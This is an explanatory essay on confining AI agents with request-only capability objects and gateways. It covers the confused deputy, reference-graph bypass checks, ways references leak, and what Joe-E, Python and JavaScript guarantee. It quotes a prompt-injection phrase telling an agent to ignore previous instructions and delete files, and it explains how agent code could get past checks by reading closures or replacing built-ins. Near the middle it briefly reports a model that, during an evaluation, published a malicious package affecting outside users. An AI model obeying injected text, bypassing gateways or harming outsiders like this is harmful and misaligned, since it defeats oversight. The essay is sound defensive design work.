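# Request-only capability objects: keeping AI agents from causing side effects except through a gateway that analyses each request

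## What is a capability, and why does it matter which objects an agent holds?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its holder to use it. For example, a program that holds a reference to an open file can read or write that file, but the reference gives it no power over anything else. The idea comes from operating-systems research of the 1960s, and some security engineers have lately returned to it because AI agents often run with broad access to a person's files, mail and accounts, and outsiders can sometimes trick them into misusing that access. A request-only capability object is one narrow use of the idea. It lets the agent request an action, but only the gateway, a separate trusted component that examines each request, can carry the action out.

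A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, then reads the output. If the output is a tool call (the name of a function, with arguments), the harness runs that function and adds the result to the text for the next round. Some harnesses also run whole programs that the model writes. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on agent safety, defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He stresses that the model's computation does nothing until a tool acts on it.

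A side effect, or "effect" for short, is any change an agent causes outside its own computation, such as a file written, a message sent or money moved. Fetching a web page is also an effect, because it sends a message out of the machine. Agent code means everything that runs under the model's influence: its tool calls, the programs it writes and the processes those programs start.

Agent code deserves suspicion even when the user and the model's maker mean well, because the model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in an e-mail, web page or file that the agent reads while working, and the model follows it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, describes a typical case in which a user wants a summary of some quarterly reports, and one of them contains an instruction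 to ignore previous instructions and delete all files. Brooker grants that alignment work and careful prompting help, but thinks they cannot guarantee safety, because people build agents for their flexible problem-solving. If the model does follow the planted instruction, the consequences depend on what agent code can reach.

### Names and open files

Two Unix commands that do the same job show how much that reach can vary. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation on combining programs that do not trust one another, compares two ways to copy a file:

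`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` line, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes two filenames to `cp` as strings, and `cp` opens the files. So `cp` must already have the power to open any file the user might mention. In the `cat` line, the shell opens both files itself and passes them to `cat` as file descriptors. A descriptor is a small number that identifies an entry in a table, which the operating system's kernel keeps where the program cannot alter it. These descriptors let `cat` read `foo.txt` and write `bar.txt`. Guessing other numbers gives it no further access, because a number without an entry refers to nothing.

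`cp` relies on ambient authority, which is power that code has merely because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without having received a reference. (Semgrep credits the term to Miller and Dean Tribble.) The descriptors that `cat` receives are capabilities.

Miller points out that on an ordinary Unix system, `cat` also runs with all of the user's authority, which it doesn't need. A corrupted `cat` could open any of the user's files by name. So handing out capabilities protects nothing until the system also takes away this ambient authority. A harness has the same problem if it offers the model one limited file tool but also runs model-written Python under the user's account.

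A sandbox with a fixed list of permissions is a common compromise. Miller objects that nobody knows in advance what a program will need, because its needs change as it runs. The problem is worse for an agent, whose task is given in a sentence typed moments before it starts. Passing references along with a request grants authority only when it is needed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

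Excess power is one trouble with ambient authority. Another can arise in a program whose code is perfectly correct.

Around 1977 the timesharing company Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it a license to write in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a license to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

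Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that each fails. If the compiler refuses file names in other directories, it breaks a useful feature. Refusing names in SYSX fails because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and because some people are entitled to put output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen boolean operators.

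His diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user gives it a reference to the output file. The compiler writes to each file through the reference it received for that purpose. A user who cannot open the billing file has no reference to pass along, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition, for programming languages, of freedom from confused-deputy attacks.

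The problem recurs with AI agents because an agent connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a shell has the combined authority of all four, as Semgrep notes. Text injected through an e-mail can therefore set off a shell command. Semgrep proposes capabilities scoped to the task. For a task involving quarterly reports, the agent would receive read access to a single folder for five minutes. An injected instruction to delete would fail because the agent holds no capability to delete.

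That is a worked example in a proposal, not an experiment, and I expect it to help less than Hardy's fix helped Tymshare.

The compiler's code fixed which reference to use for each purpose, whereas a model chooses each time. Injected text can influence which of the agent's references the model chooses.

### Objects that act only through references

According to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that many computations would share. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. The program referred to an entry by its position in the list, much as a Unix program uses a file descriptor.

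Forty years later Miller's thesis set out the same structure for the objects of a programming language, where an object is a bundle of code and references to other objects. An object's variables do the work of the 1966 list. In the object-capability model, objects can interact only by sending messages on references they hold, and a message can carry further references as arguments. That leaves four ways for agent code to hold a reference to, say, a mailer (an object that sends e-mail):

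- By initial conditions: agent code already holds the reference when the system starts.
- By parenthood: agent code creates the mailer, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- By endowment: the harness holds a reference to the mailer and creates the agent code with that reference already inside.
- By introduction: an object that holds references to both sends agent code a message with the mailer as an argument.

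Parenthood, or creating a new object, doesn't give an agent access to anything it couldn't already reach, because the new object starts with only the references its creator could give it. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". For example, if an agent writes its own mailer but has no reference to the network to give it, the mailer can't send mail.

Primitive devices connect the system to the outside world, and an object can affect that world only by sending a message to an output device it can access. Every side effect therefore travels along a chain of references that ends at a device. The model is idealised in that it leaves out covert channels. It also excludes languages that permit forged pointers or shared mutable global variables, including ordinary C++ and Java.

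Miller also separates permission, which is a direct reference, from authority, which is the ability to cause an effect, including through somebody else. If Alice can write the password file and writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority to write it but not permission. Agent code that sends requests to a gateway is in Bob's position, with the gateway in Alice's. If the gateway approves every request, the agent can do about as much as it could without the gateway.

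Nobody can compute in general what a program will eventually be able to affect, because that depends on how all the programs involved behave. Miller's answer is to compute sets that are certainly too large. Call the true eventual authority EA. TA is the bound that comes from the graph of references alone, and BA is the tighter bound that also uses the known behaviour of some objects. Then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

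If "agent code can affect the bank account" is missing from TA or BA, it is also missing from EA, so the agent code can't affect the account. If it is present in TA or BA, the agent code might be able to. When a gateway sits between the agent and the account, the graph always shows that the agent might affect the account. The graph can still show whether any path to the account avoids the gateway. Everything else depends on the gateway's behaviour, including whether it ever hands over its own reference to the account.

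### A check that nothing skips

The requirement that no path bypass the checker predates Miller's thesis. It appears in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that the US Air Force had asked to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Walls around the machine don't stop such a user, or agent code that an injected instruction has subverted.

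The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. His example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse and several teams had broken into it.

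Anderson said that if a team fails to break into a system in an exercise, the system's security is still unknown. He therefore wanted something small enough to analyse.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the "always invoked" requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, which means that every access to a protected object goes through the check that governs it. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it makes remembered approvals suspect because the authority behind them may have changed.

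By Anderson's reasoning, any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard as the monitor. This apparatus is usually called the trusted computing base, meaning all the components whose failure would break the guarantee. In an agent system, it includes the gateway and whatever keeps agent code from going around it, such as the language runtime, the kernel and the hardware.

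Neither a capability nor a check is enough alone. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that counts as incontestable proof of the right to access, so an agent that holds an ordinary mailer can send anyone a message with any content. A check that looks only at who is asking can also fail, as it did when Tymshare's operating system checked the request to open the billing file and approved it. A request-only proxy tries to combine the two by giving the agent a capability to ask. The design question is whether a programmer can give an agent a set of objects that is useful enough for real work but doesn't let it cause any effect that hasn't been examined.

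## How does an object that can only make requests stop an agent from acting directly?

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from suppliers, matches each one to an order and pays what is due. The method call `bank.transfer(payee, amount)` moves the money. If the harness gives the agent the `bank` object, a prompt injection in one invoice can lead the model to call `transfer` with a thief's account number.

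A request-only design keeps the executor, `bank`, away from the agent. The agent instead gets a request-only proxy, an object with one method, `request(...)`, which takes a description of a payment and returns a short answer. The gateway sits between the proxy and `bank`, and holds the only reference to `bank`.

### The invoice agent in pseudocode

```
function make_gateway(bank):
    function handle(raw):
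        answer = "refused"
        try:
            req = freeze({ payee:  plain_text(raw.payee),
                           amount: whole_cents(raw.amount) })
            findings = analyse(req)
            if decide(req, findings) == "allow":
                answer = "unknown"
                bank.transfer(req.payee, req.amount)
                answer = "paid"
        catch error:
            write_private_log(error)
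        return answer
    return freeze({ request: handle })

payments = make_gateway(connect_to_bank(credentials))
erase(credentials)
agent = load(agent_program, { payments: payments, invoices: invoice_texts })
agent.run()
```

The four lines at the bottom are trusted start-up code that runs first. They connect to the bank and pass the resulting object straight into `make_gateway` without storing it in a variable. The function `handle`, defined inside `make_gateway`, can still use the local variable `bank` after `make_gateway` returns. This makes `handle` a closure, a function that keeps access to variables from where it was defined, and this closure is the gateway. The pseudocode assumes that outside code can't look inside a closure, which is true in some programming languages but far from true in others.

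The start-up code then erases the bank credentials, because agent code that found them could open its own connection. Finally, it loads the agent program with the proxy and the invoice text. Freezing the proxy stops one piece of agent code from replacing `request` with its own function, which another piece would then call.

Now say that a paper merchant sends an invoice for €1,240. Agent code calls `payments.request` with the merchant's account number and the amount "1,240.00".

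The gateway first copies both fields and freezes the copy. It can't use the original because the argument comes from agent code and may be a live object that returns a different value each time it is read. Meyerovich, Felt and Miller (2010) describe this attack in *Object Views*, on web pages whose scripts share objects. A script checks a web address against a list of permitted ones, and the attacker passes an object whose `toString` method returns a permitted address during the check and another address when the browser uses it. An attacker could do the same with an account number, so that `analyse` receives the merchant's number and `bank.transfer` receives the thief's. To prevent this, `plain_text` reads the field once and accepts only an ordinary string.

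The function `whole_cents` turns "1,240.00" and "1240" into the same integer, 124000. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, likewise converts equivalent proposals to one canonical form before applying any policy, so that an agent can't get a different decision by writing the same action differently.

Next, `analyse` examines the request, for example by comparing the account number with the supplier's record, and `decide` turns the findings into a verdict. If either function crashes, `answer` is still "refused" and no money moves. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this fail-closed. A fail-open policy permits the action when the checking code breaks.

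If the verdict is "allow", the gateway sets the answer to "unknown" just before calling `bank.transfer` with the frozen copy, because the connection can drop after the bank has moved the money but before the confirmation arrives. If the answer were "refused" instead, the agent might ask again and pay twice. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) stresses that approving a request, issuing a command and changing the state of the world are separate events, and that a failed workflow doesn't prove that nothing changed.

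The agent receives one of three strings. There is nothing it can do with a string except read it.

If the model follows an injected instruction and requests a payment to the thief, that request goes through `analyse` like any other, and a poor analysis may approve it. But if the model writes a program that calls `bank.transfer(...)` directly, the call fails because `bank` is not defined in that program.

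Agent code can also send malformed requests, or ten thousand requests a minute. Miller distinguishes two standards for an object that receives such requests. A defensively consistent object never gives incorrect service to its well-behaved clients, whatever its other clients do, although a hostile client may stop it from giving any service. A defensively correct object also keeps serving its well-behaved clients. Miller considers defensive correctness infeasible between objects that share a process, because any of them can use up the memory. The gateway should therefore be defensively consistent, so that a malformed request can't corrupt the handling of the next one, though a flood of requests may still delay the payroll.

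Some current systems separate approval from execution. In *AgentCap* (2026), the agent proposes a tool call with a declared intent, and a policy engine checks the agent, the request and the session. If every check passes, the engine issues a short-lived signed token. The agent sends the token with its call to a gateway, which verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool server. Because the agent holds the token between approval and execution, the gateway has to make sure that the call it receives is the one the engine approved. In the pseudocode, `handle` does both the approval and the execution on one frozen copy of the request, and the agent never holds an approval.

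Separating the request from its execution also makes testing easier. *ETAS* (2026), which presents a programming language for agent systems, notes that code which calls the network or file system directly needs rewriting, or a layer of stand-ins, before it can run in a simulation. To test the invoice agent, a tester passes `make_gateway` a fake bank and leaves the agent program unchanged. One line of start-up code then determines whether a run is real, and somebody can still get that line wrong. *ETAS* describes an Anthropic security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 was told it was working in an offline simulation. A configuration error left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package that affected outside users.

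### Checks that agent code can avoid

Many agent systems check actions but still let the agent reach the executor. Their checks may be as good as the gateway's, but the agent can bypass them by calling the executor directly.

Programmers often put the check inside the tool. For example, a function `pay_invoice` checks the payee and then calls `bank.transfer`. If that function holds the only reference to `bank`, it is a small gateway and the design is sound. But if it gets `bank` from the surrounding program, a refund tool or a script written by the model can also get `bank` and call it without the check. Each new tool also needs its own check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code has 43 tools, each of which declares its own validation and permission checking. At the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent sends everything through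 one shell call, so a check inside that tool would have to predict what an arbitrary shell command will do.

A second common arrangement is the hook, a function that the agent framework is supposed to call before it runs any tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent in which a hook script receives the details of each tool call and can block the call or change its arguments. This puts the policy in one place, but enforcing it depends on every part of the framework calling the hook. *ETAS* cites a case in which a session required approval for sensitive tools, but a delegated agent started in automatic mode and ran its tool calls without sending the parent any approval request.

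Hooks also differ in what they can prevent. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a library that attaches one policy to many agent frameworks, and found that some of them offer no way to block an action before it happens. On those frameworks, the library can only withhold the result of a tool that has already run. This can help when the tool reads a confidential file, but not when the tool is `bank.transfer`, because the money has already been sent. They publish a table of the places where enforcement is impossible, because a framework that advertises "enforcement enabled" when it can only withhold results will mislead its users.

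The wrapper with a reachable original is harder to spot, because its code can look exactly like a gateway. Meyerovich and colleagues give an example from the browser. A script wants to limit which addresses a frame may load, so it saves the frame's `assign` method in a private variable and puts a checking function in its place:

```
var orig = frame1.location.assign;
frame1.location.assign = function (url) {
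    if (wlist[url]) orig.call(this, url); };
```

An attacker can take the same method from a second frame and call it on the first, with `frame2.location.assign.call(frame1, url)`. The attacker can also set `frame1.location.href`, which changes the address without using `assign`. In the first attack the original method is still reachable by another path, and in the second a different object has the same effect. An invoice system would have the first problem if the harness replaced `bank.transfer` with a checked version while a list called `connections` still held the original object. It would have the second if the bank also offered a `pay_batch` method that the harness didn't wrap.

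A rough way to tell these arrangements from a real gateway is to delete the component that does the checking and see whether the agent can still make payments. With the hook deleted, payments continue unchecked, and with the wrapper deleted, the agent calls the original. Deleting the gateway from the pseudocode above stops payments, because nothing the agent can reach is able to make one.

### The graph with the gateway removed

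That test has an exact form. Draw every object as a node and every reference as an arrow from the object that holds it to the object it refers to. At start-up the invoice system looks like this, with one addition, a reporting program that the accounts department runs and that also uses the bank:

```
agent code        → proxy → gateway → bank
agent code        → invoice texts
gateway           → supplier records
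reporting program → bank
```

Now remove the gateway and every arrow that touches it. The design has no bypass if no path then leads from agent code to an executor. In symbols, let A be the set of agent-code objects, X the set of executors, and G − g the graph without the gateway g. The condition is

Reach(G − g, A) ∩ X = ∅

where Reach means everything that one can get to by following arrows. With the gateway gone, agent code reaches the proxy, which now leads nowhere, and the invoice texts. The reporting program still leads to the bank, but no arrow leads from the agent to the reporting program. So the gateway needn't strictly be the only holder of the executor. Being the only holder is just the easiest way to satisfy the condition, since each further holder is one more object to keep out of the agent's reach.

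Suppose a developer notices that the agent sometimes requests payment of an invoice that somebody has already paid. The reporting program has that information, so the developer passes it to the agent. This adds one arrow:

```
agent code → reporting program → bank
```

That path remains when the gateway is removed, so the condition fails. If the reporting program has no method that moves money, the agent can't exploit the path, but the graph doesn't show this because it gives only Miller's loose bound TA. The developer can read the reporting program's code, vouch for it and count it as part of the trusted computing base. It is usually easier to remove the arrow and have trusted code give the agent a list of paid invoice numbers.

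Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, define bypass in nearly the same way, as an effect produced by a route that did not cross the boundary. They count a boundary as non-bypassable only if at least one feasible route exists and every feasible route crosses it. Without the first condition, a gateway with no connection to the bank would count as non-bypassable even though it could not make payments. They also judge bypass separately for each route, because a single run can contain a refused request and a successful transfer by another route. A "refused" entry in the gateway's log is therefore not evidence that the money stayed in the account.

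In its security argument, *Faramesh* defines executors as having no access path that avoids the check, whether through credentials, network routes or privileges. It follows that every effect comes after a recorded permit. The inference is valid, but it assumes that no such path exists, and whoever deploys the system has to ensure this.

### Why one look at the graph is not enough

Objects can pass references to one another while a program runs, so the condition has to hold after every step. A graph that satisfies it at one step may fail it at the next if some object gives agent code a reference to `bank`.

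Checking every possible run is hopeless, but Miller's rules on how references spread make it unnecessary. Call everything that agent code can reach without going through the gateway the agent's side, and suppose that it contains no executor at the moment. Consider what the next step could be:

- An object on the agent's side creates a new object. This brings no executor, because parenthood gives no new access.
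- Objects on the agent's side pass references to each other. The set of things they can reach doesn't grow.
- An object on the agent's side passes a reference to the gateway. This adds an arrow that starts at the gateway, and that arrow disappears when one removes the gateway.
- An object outside sends a message to the agent's side with a reference in it. This step can bring an executor across.

Return values belong to the last case because Miller treats a return as another message. An outside object can send a message to the agent's side only if it already holds a reference into that side. In the invoice system, only the start-up code and the gateway hold such references. If a programmer checks that neither of them ever sends an executor, or anything that leads to one, that check covers every run of every program the model might write.

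`handle` copies the agent's argument, which keeps the number of such objects small. If the gateway passed the original argument to the bank object or the log, they would also hold references to objects on the agent's side, and the programmer would have to check them too.

### Tools the model cannot see

Agent frameworks often limit a model by leaving tools out of the list that the harness sends it. This usually doesn't remove any arrows from the graph.

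OpenDev has a Planner, a secondary agent that explores a codebase and writes a plan. Bui explains that the Planner can't write to the code because its schema, the list of tool descriptions sent to the model, leaves out the write tools, and that no runtime check is involved. Bui's conclusion that this eliminates the possibility of write attempts during planning seems too strong. All the secondary agents share a tool registry that includes the write tools, and a model can produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list, perhaps because it saw the name in a file. Filtering the list doesn't stop such a call once it arrives, so OpenDev's other defences, including an approval system, would have to catch it.

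*Harness Engineering* counts 69 tools in Hermes, another of the eleven agents, that register themselves when the program loads. A separate layer then selects which tools the model sees on each platform. OpenCode gives GPT-family models a patch tool instead of the ordinary editing tools. Shorter or better-chosen tool lists may well help a model work, but if a harness of this kind ran model-written programs in its own process, those programs could look in the registry and call any tool they found there.

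The harness withholds a tool by giving the agent a registry that doesn't contain it. The Planner would need a second registry with only the reading tools. Bui's design shares one registry so that new agents take few resources to create, but a separate table of references to a few dozen tools would use very little memory.

### How references get out by mistake

Even when the programmer means to withhold the executor, ordinary coding habits can give it away.

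The most obvious way to leak the executor is through a readable field. Many programmers would write the proxy as a class that stores the executor in `self.bank`. In a language without enforced private fields, agent code can then get the executor by reading `payments.bank`. The closure in the pseudocode avoids this because it has no such field.

A live object in the return value is easier to miss. Suppose `bank.transfer` returns a receipt object, and the gateway passes it on so that the agent can file the receipt number. The receipt has a field for the account, which has a field for the connection it came from. The agent can follow these fields and reach `bank` in three steps. The gateway can prevent this by copying out the receipt number and returning only that, as a string.

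Callbacks send references the same way, although they don't look like return values. If `request` accepted a second argument, a function to call when the payment completes, the gateway might call it with the receipt object. Meyerovich and colleagues list a subtler version, in which a wrapper accepts an object from untrusted code and then calls one of its methods with an unwrapped object as the argument. A gateway would do this if it compared payees with `raw.payee.equals(supplier)`, which would run the agent's own `equals` method and pass it the unwrapped supplier record.

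Code reviewers are most likely to miss leaks through exceptions, because no line of code explicitly sends an exception to the agent. If `bank.transfer` fails and the gateway doesn't catch the error, the agent receives the error object. That object may refer to the failed connection or include the credentials in its message. In Python, an exception also gives access to the local variables of the functions it passed through, including `bank`. The pseudocode therefore writes the error to a private log and returns "unknown" to the agent.

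Strings and numbers are safe return values only if no string grants access by itself. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell describe a failure of this kind in the Tahoe file system, where a capability is a long random string and anyone who has the string has the access. A user with full access to a directory can put its read-write string into a file there, and a user with read-only access can then read the string and gain write access. This contradicts the designers' claim that read-only access to a directory gives only read-only access to everything inside it. An invoice gateway would have the same weakness if it returned the full text of a bank's confirmation and that text contained a session token. It is better for the gateway to return a few named fields than all the text it receives.

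A reference graph can also miss data that a service stores. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a harness whose `chat` tool lets agent code query a second language model. The type system ensures that no capability passes through the tool, but it can't check what happens inside the model service, so the harness must separately guarantee that the service keeps no data between queries.

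### Weaker references for objects the agent does need

Returning plain data works well for payments but becomes awkward when the agent needs to explore something large, such as an accounts system with records of suppliers, orders and past invoices. Capability programmers have several ways to provide a live object with less power than the original.

Attenuation means wrapping a capability in an object that allows less, then passing on only the wrapper. In an example from Meyerovich and colleagues, Alice shares a bank account object with Bob through a wrapper that lets him read `amount` and call `deposit`. The wrapper blocks everything Alice hasn't listed. An invoice agent could similarly receive a wrapper around the reporting program that permits only one method, `is_paid(number)`.

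The wrapper holds a reference to the full object, so the graph still contains a path from the agent to the bank, and the bank's protection depends on the wrapper's code. A designer who uses attenuation should therefore remove the gateway and every such wrapper from the graph before looking for paths, and should analyse each wrapper as carefully as the gateway. This is a lot of work if there are many wrappers. Miller thinks this is partly offset because a wrapper with little authority can do little damage when it has a bug.

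A revocable forwarder is a wrapper that can be switched off. Miller presents a version that Redell devised in 1974. Trusted code creates a forwarder and a gate that share a variable, `enabled`. The forwarder passes messages to the target while the variable is true and throws an error otherwise. The agent gets the forwarder, and an operator keeps the gate. After the operator uses the gate to set `enabled` to false, the agent still holds its reference to the forwarder but can no longer reach the target through it.

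Stefan and Mitchell tested this pattern with Murϕ, a model checker that enumerates every state a small system can reach. They found no fault when only one message could be in transit at a time. When several could, Murϕ found a sequence in which the forwarder checks whether access is enabled and receives the answer "true", the owner then revokes access, and the forwarder still sends the message based on the old answer. They reproduced the failure in code running across three processes. They fixed it by having the gate forward the message itself, so that the check and the sending happen together. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the new version without finding a violation. The model was small and left out the creation of new objects, so the result is good evidence about the pattern but weaker evidence about a whole system that uses it.

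The repair doesn't help if the order to revoke arrives late, and an attacker can delay that order by flooding the system with messages. Stefan and Mitchell propose merging the gate with the object that orders the revocation. For the invoice agent, that suggests keeping the off switch inside the gateway, next to the call to `bank.transfer`. A separate service that the gateway queries over a network would bring back the original fault.

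Attenuators and forwarders share one more weakness, which is that the target may answer with a reference to itself. Stefan and Mitchell describe a forwarder that passes on only `read` messages. If the object behind it responds to `read` by returning itself, the reader gets the unwrapped object and can write. A membrane prevents this by wrapping whatever crosses it. Reduced to its core, Miller's version is

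```
function wrap(x):
    if is_plain_data(x): return x
    return proxy(on_call(method, args):
        return wrap(x.call(method, wrap_each(args))))
```

When the agent calls a method on a wrapped object, the membrane makes the real call and wraps the result, so every object the agent reaches by following references is also wrapped. The membrane wraps arguments too. If the agent passes in a callback, the accounts system receives a wrapped callback, and the membrane wraps any object that the accounts system passes to it. Plain data passes through unchanged, so a membrane would not have protected Tahoe, where a string can be a capability. Murϕ found no violation of the membrane pattern, even with several messages in transit.

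These lines only keep the membrane in place. The programmer adds the rules where the real call happens. In *Efficient Dynamic Access Analysis Using JavaScript Proxies*, Keil and Thiemann (2013) attach a pattern of permitted paths to each wrapper. If the pattern for an object is `a.b`, the agent may read `a`, and the object it gets back carries the remaining pattern, `b`. When code can reach one object by two paths, the patterns for both apply. Their example is a Gmail address book, which attackers had once extracted. The pattern lets a web page read each contact's name but not the e-mail address, the phone numbers or the account's authentication token.

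An invoice agent could use such a pattern to browse supplier records and see names and order numbers. Payments should still go through `request`, because a membrane that forwarded `transfer` would not examine the payment, even if it wrapped everything the call returned.

All of this assumes that agent code can interact with a wrapper only by calling it. In the JavaScript that Meyerovich and colleagues used, a function could inspect the call stack and read the arguments passed to its caller. They concluded that no wrapper could prevent this and that the underlying platform had to.

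## What must the programming language guarantee for the proxy to hold?

The invoice gateway keeps `bank` in a local variable, and its protection assumes that agent code can do nothing to the proxy except call it. A more carefully written proxy can't secure that assumption, because the language determines what one piece of code can do to another in the same process. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, call a language capability-safe if sending messages to objects is the only way to produce effects, programs can't forge references, and no mutable state is globally accessible. For somebody checking a real language, this comes to five guarantees:

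1. Memory safety: agent code can't turn a number into a reference, or read memory that it has no reference to.
2. Private state: an object can hold a reference that other code can't read.
3. No reflection that defeats privacy. Reflection means the features that let a running program inspect and alter other code.
4. No authority in global objects: code that starts without references can't open files or connections by name.
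5. No shared mutable built-ins: agent code can't change the functions that the gateway itself relies on.

### What Joe-E took out of Java

Java almost meets this list. Mettler, Wagner and Close searched the language for features that break any of the guarantees, and *Joe-E* (2010) presents the subset of Java without them. A verifier rejects any source file that uses a forbidden feature. A program that passes is still ordinary Java, so it works with the standard compiler and runtime.

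The language must first guarantee memory safety, because the other guarantees depend on it. In C, a program can treat any number as a memory address, so hostile code could search all of the process's memory for the bank connection. In a type-safe language, code can get a reference to an object only by creating the object or by receiving the reference. Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, concludes that if code has a file object, somebody must have authorised it to have one. Java has this property unless a program defines a native method, whose body is written in a language such as C. Joe-E forbids programs from defining native methods.

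Mettler and colleagues use an append-only log to explain privacy and reflection. The class has a private text buffer and one public method, `write`, which adds text to the end. In ordinary Java, any code that holds the log can use reflection to bypass `private` and take the buffer, so a reviewer would have to read the entire application to be sure that no code can erase an entry. The reviewer can't do that when an agent is involved, because the application then includes programs that the model hasn't written yet. Joe-E doesn't provide that reflection feature, so the reviewer only has to read the class to confirm that no code can erase an entry.

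Much of Java's ambient authority comes from its standard library. Any code can pass a string to the `File` constructor and get an object that reads, writes or deletes the file of that name. Joe-E "tames" the library by listing the constructors, methods and fields that programs may use. Some dangerous methods and constructors look harmless. A program can call `getParentFile()` repeatedly to climb from one permitted file to the root directory. Another constructor opens a named file inside a given directory, as a capability should, but if the directory is null it opens any file on the machine. Joe-E's own library offers a wrapper that rejects null.

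Mettler and colleagues consider taming a substantial weakness of their approach. The work is slow, and one wrongly permitted method can break the guarantee. Reviewers of an earlier project, the DarpaBrowser, found several such mistakes in the language E's list of permitted methods, and Joe-E's list may contain some too. For the invoice agent, one overlooked constructor that opens a network connection would let agent code send the invoices to anybody without making a request.

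Java's static fields are another kind of global. They belong to a class instead of an object, so code can reach them without holding a reference to any object. If the gateway kept its approved suppliers in a public static table, agent code could add a thief's account number. Joe-E requires static fields to hold only immutable data, and everything that data refers to must also be immutable.

The remaining rules mostly concern failure. An attacker can nearly fill the stack with recursive calls and then call `request`, so that the gateway runs out of stack space partway through. If this happens after the gateway has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, agent code that catches the error could request the same payment again. Joe-E forbids programs to catch such errors or to use `finally`, so no Joe-E code runs after one. It also requires exceptions to be immutable, so an exception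 that the programmer forgets to catch can't carry a capability out of the gateway.

In return, a reviewer can draw strong conclusions from very little code. In one example, a graphics program uses an untrusted plugin to decode images. The plugin's interface accepts bytes and returns a bitmap, and the verifier checks that the plugin is immutable. A hostile plugin can return the wrong picture, but it can't send anything over the network or remember one image while decoding the next. An invoice parser with the same kind of interface could misread an invoice but couldn't pass it on to a competitor.

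The Waterken web server used Joe-E to host mutually untrusted applications in a single Java process. But Joe-E suits only new code, because most existing Java breaks its rules. Any ordinary Java in the same program can undermine the Joe-E parts, so that code is part of the trusted computing base. Joe-E also does not limit how much processor time or memory a program uses.

### Python's open closures

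In ordinary Python, the closure in the gateway's pseudocode doesn't hide `bank` from agent code. Every Python function has a `__closure__` attribute that lets any code holding the function read the variables it captured, so agent code that holds `payments.request` can get `bank`. Storing `bank` in an attribute whose name starts with an underscore doesn't help either, because the underscore marks the attribute as private only by convention, which the interpreter doesn't enforce.

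Even if Python hid its closures, agent code could import the standard modules for files and sockets without being given any reference. It could also change the gateway. A Python module is a mutable object shared by all code in the process, so agent code could assign a new function to the name `analyse`, and the gateway would call that function on the next request. The standard module `ctypes` also gives access to raw memory. Ordinary Python provides none of the five guarantees against hostile code.

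A proxy in the same process can still catch mistakes. agex's *Security Model* calls its Python environment for agents a "walled garden", not a fortress. The environment is mainly meant to prevent foreseeable errors, such as an agent deleting files. Its developers accept less isolation than a virtual machine would give in exchange for easier integration.

These requirements on the harness's language matter little if the harness never runs model-written programs. If it only parses tool calls, looks up each name in a table and passes the arguments as plain data, the model can't read `__closure__`, because a tool call can't express that. Agent code is in effect restricted to a tiny language in which all five guarantees hold, even though the harness is written in Python. The guarantees stop holding once somebody adds a tool that runs Python scripts inside the harness's process. If the scripts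 run in a separate process, the protection depends on the operating system instead.

### JavaScript and its shared built-ins

Ordinary JavaScript is better placed than Python, since it is memory-safe and other code can't read the variables that a function has captured. Its main weakness is the fifth guarantee. All the arrays in a program inherit their methods from one shared object, `Array.prototype`, and any code can replace those methods. Suppose the gateway checks a payee like this:

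```
if (approved.includes(req.payee)) ...
```

If agent code has replaced `includes` with a function that always returns true, the gateway approves every payee, and a reviewer who read the gateway's source would find nothing wrong.

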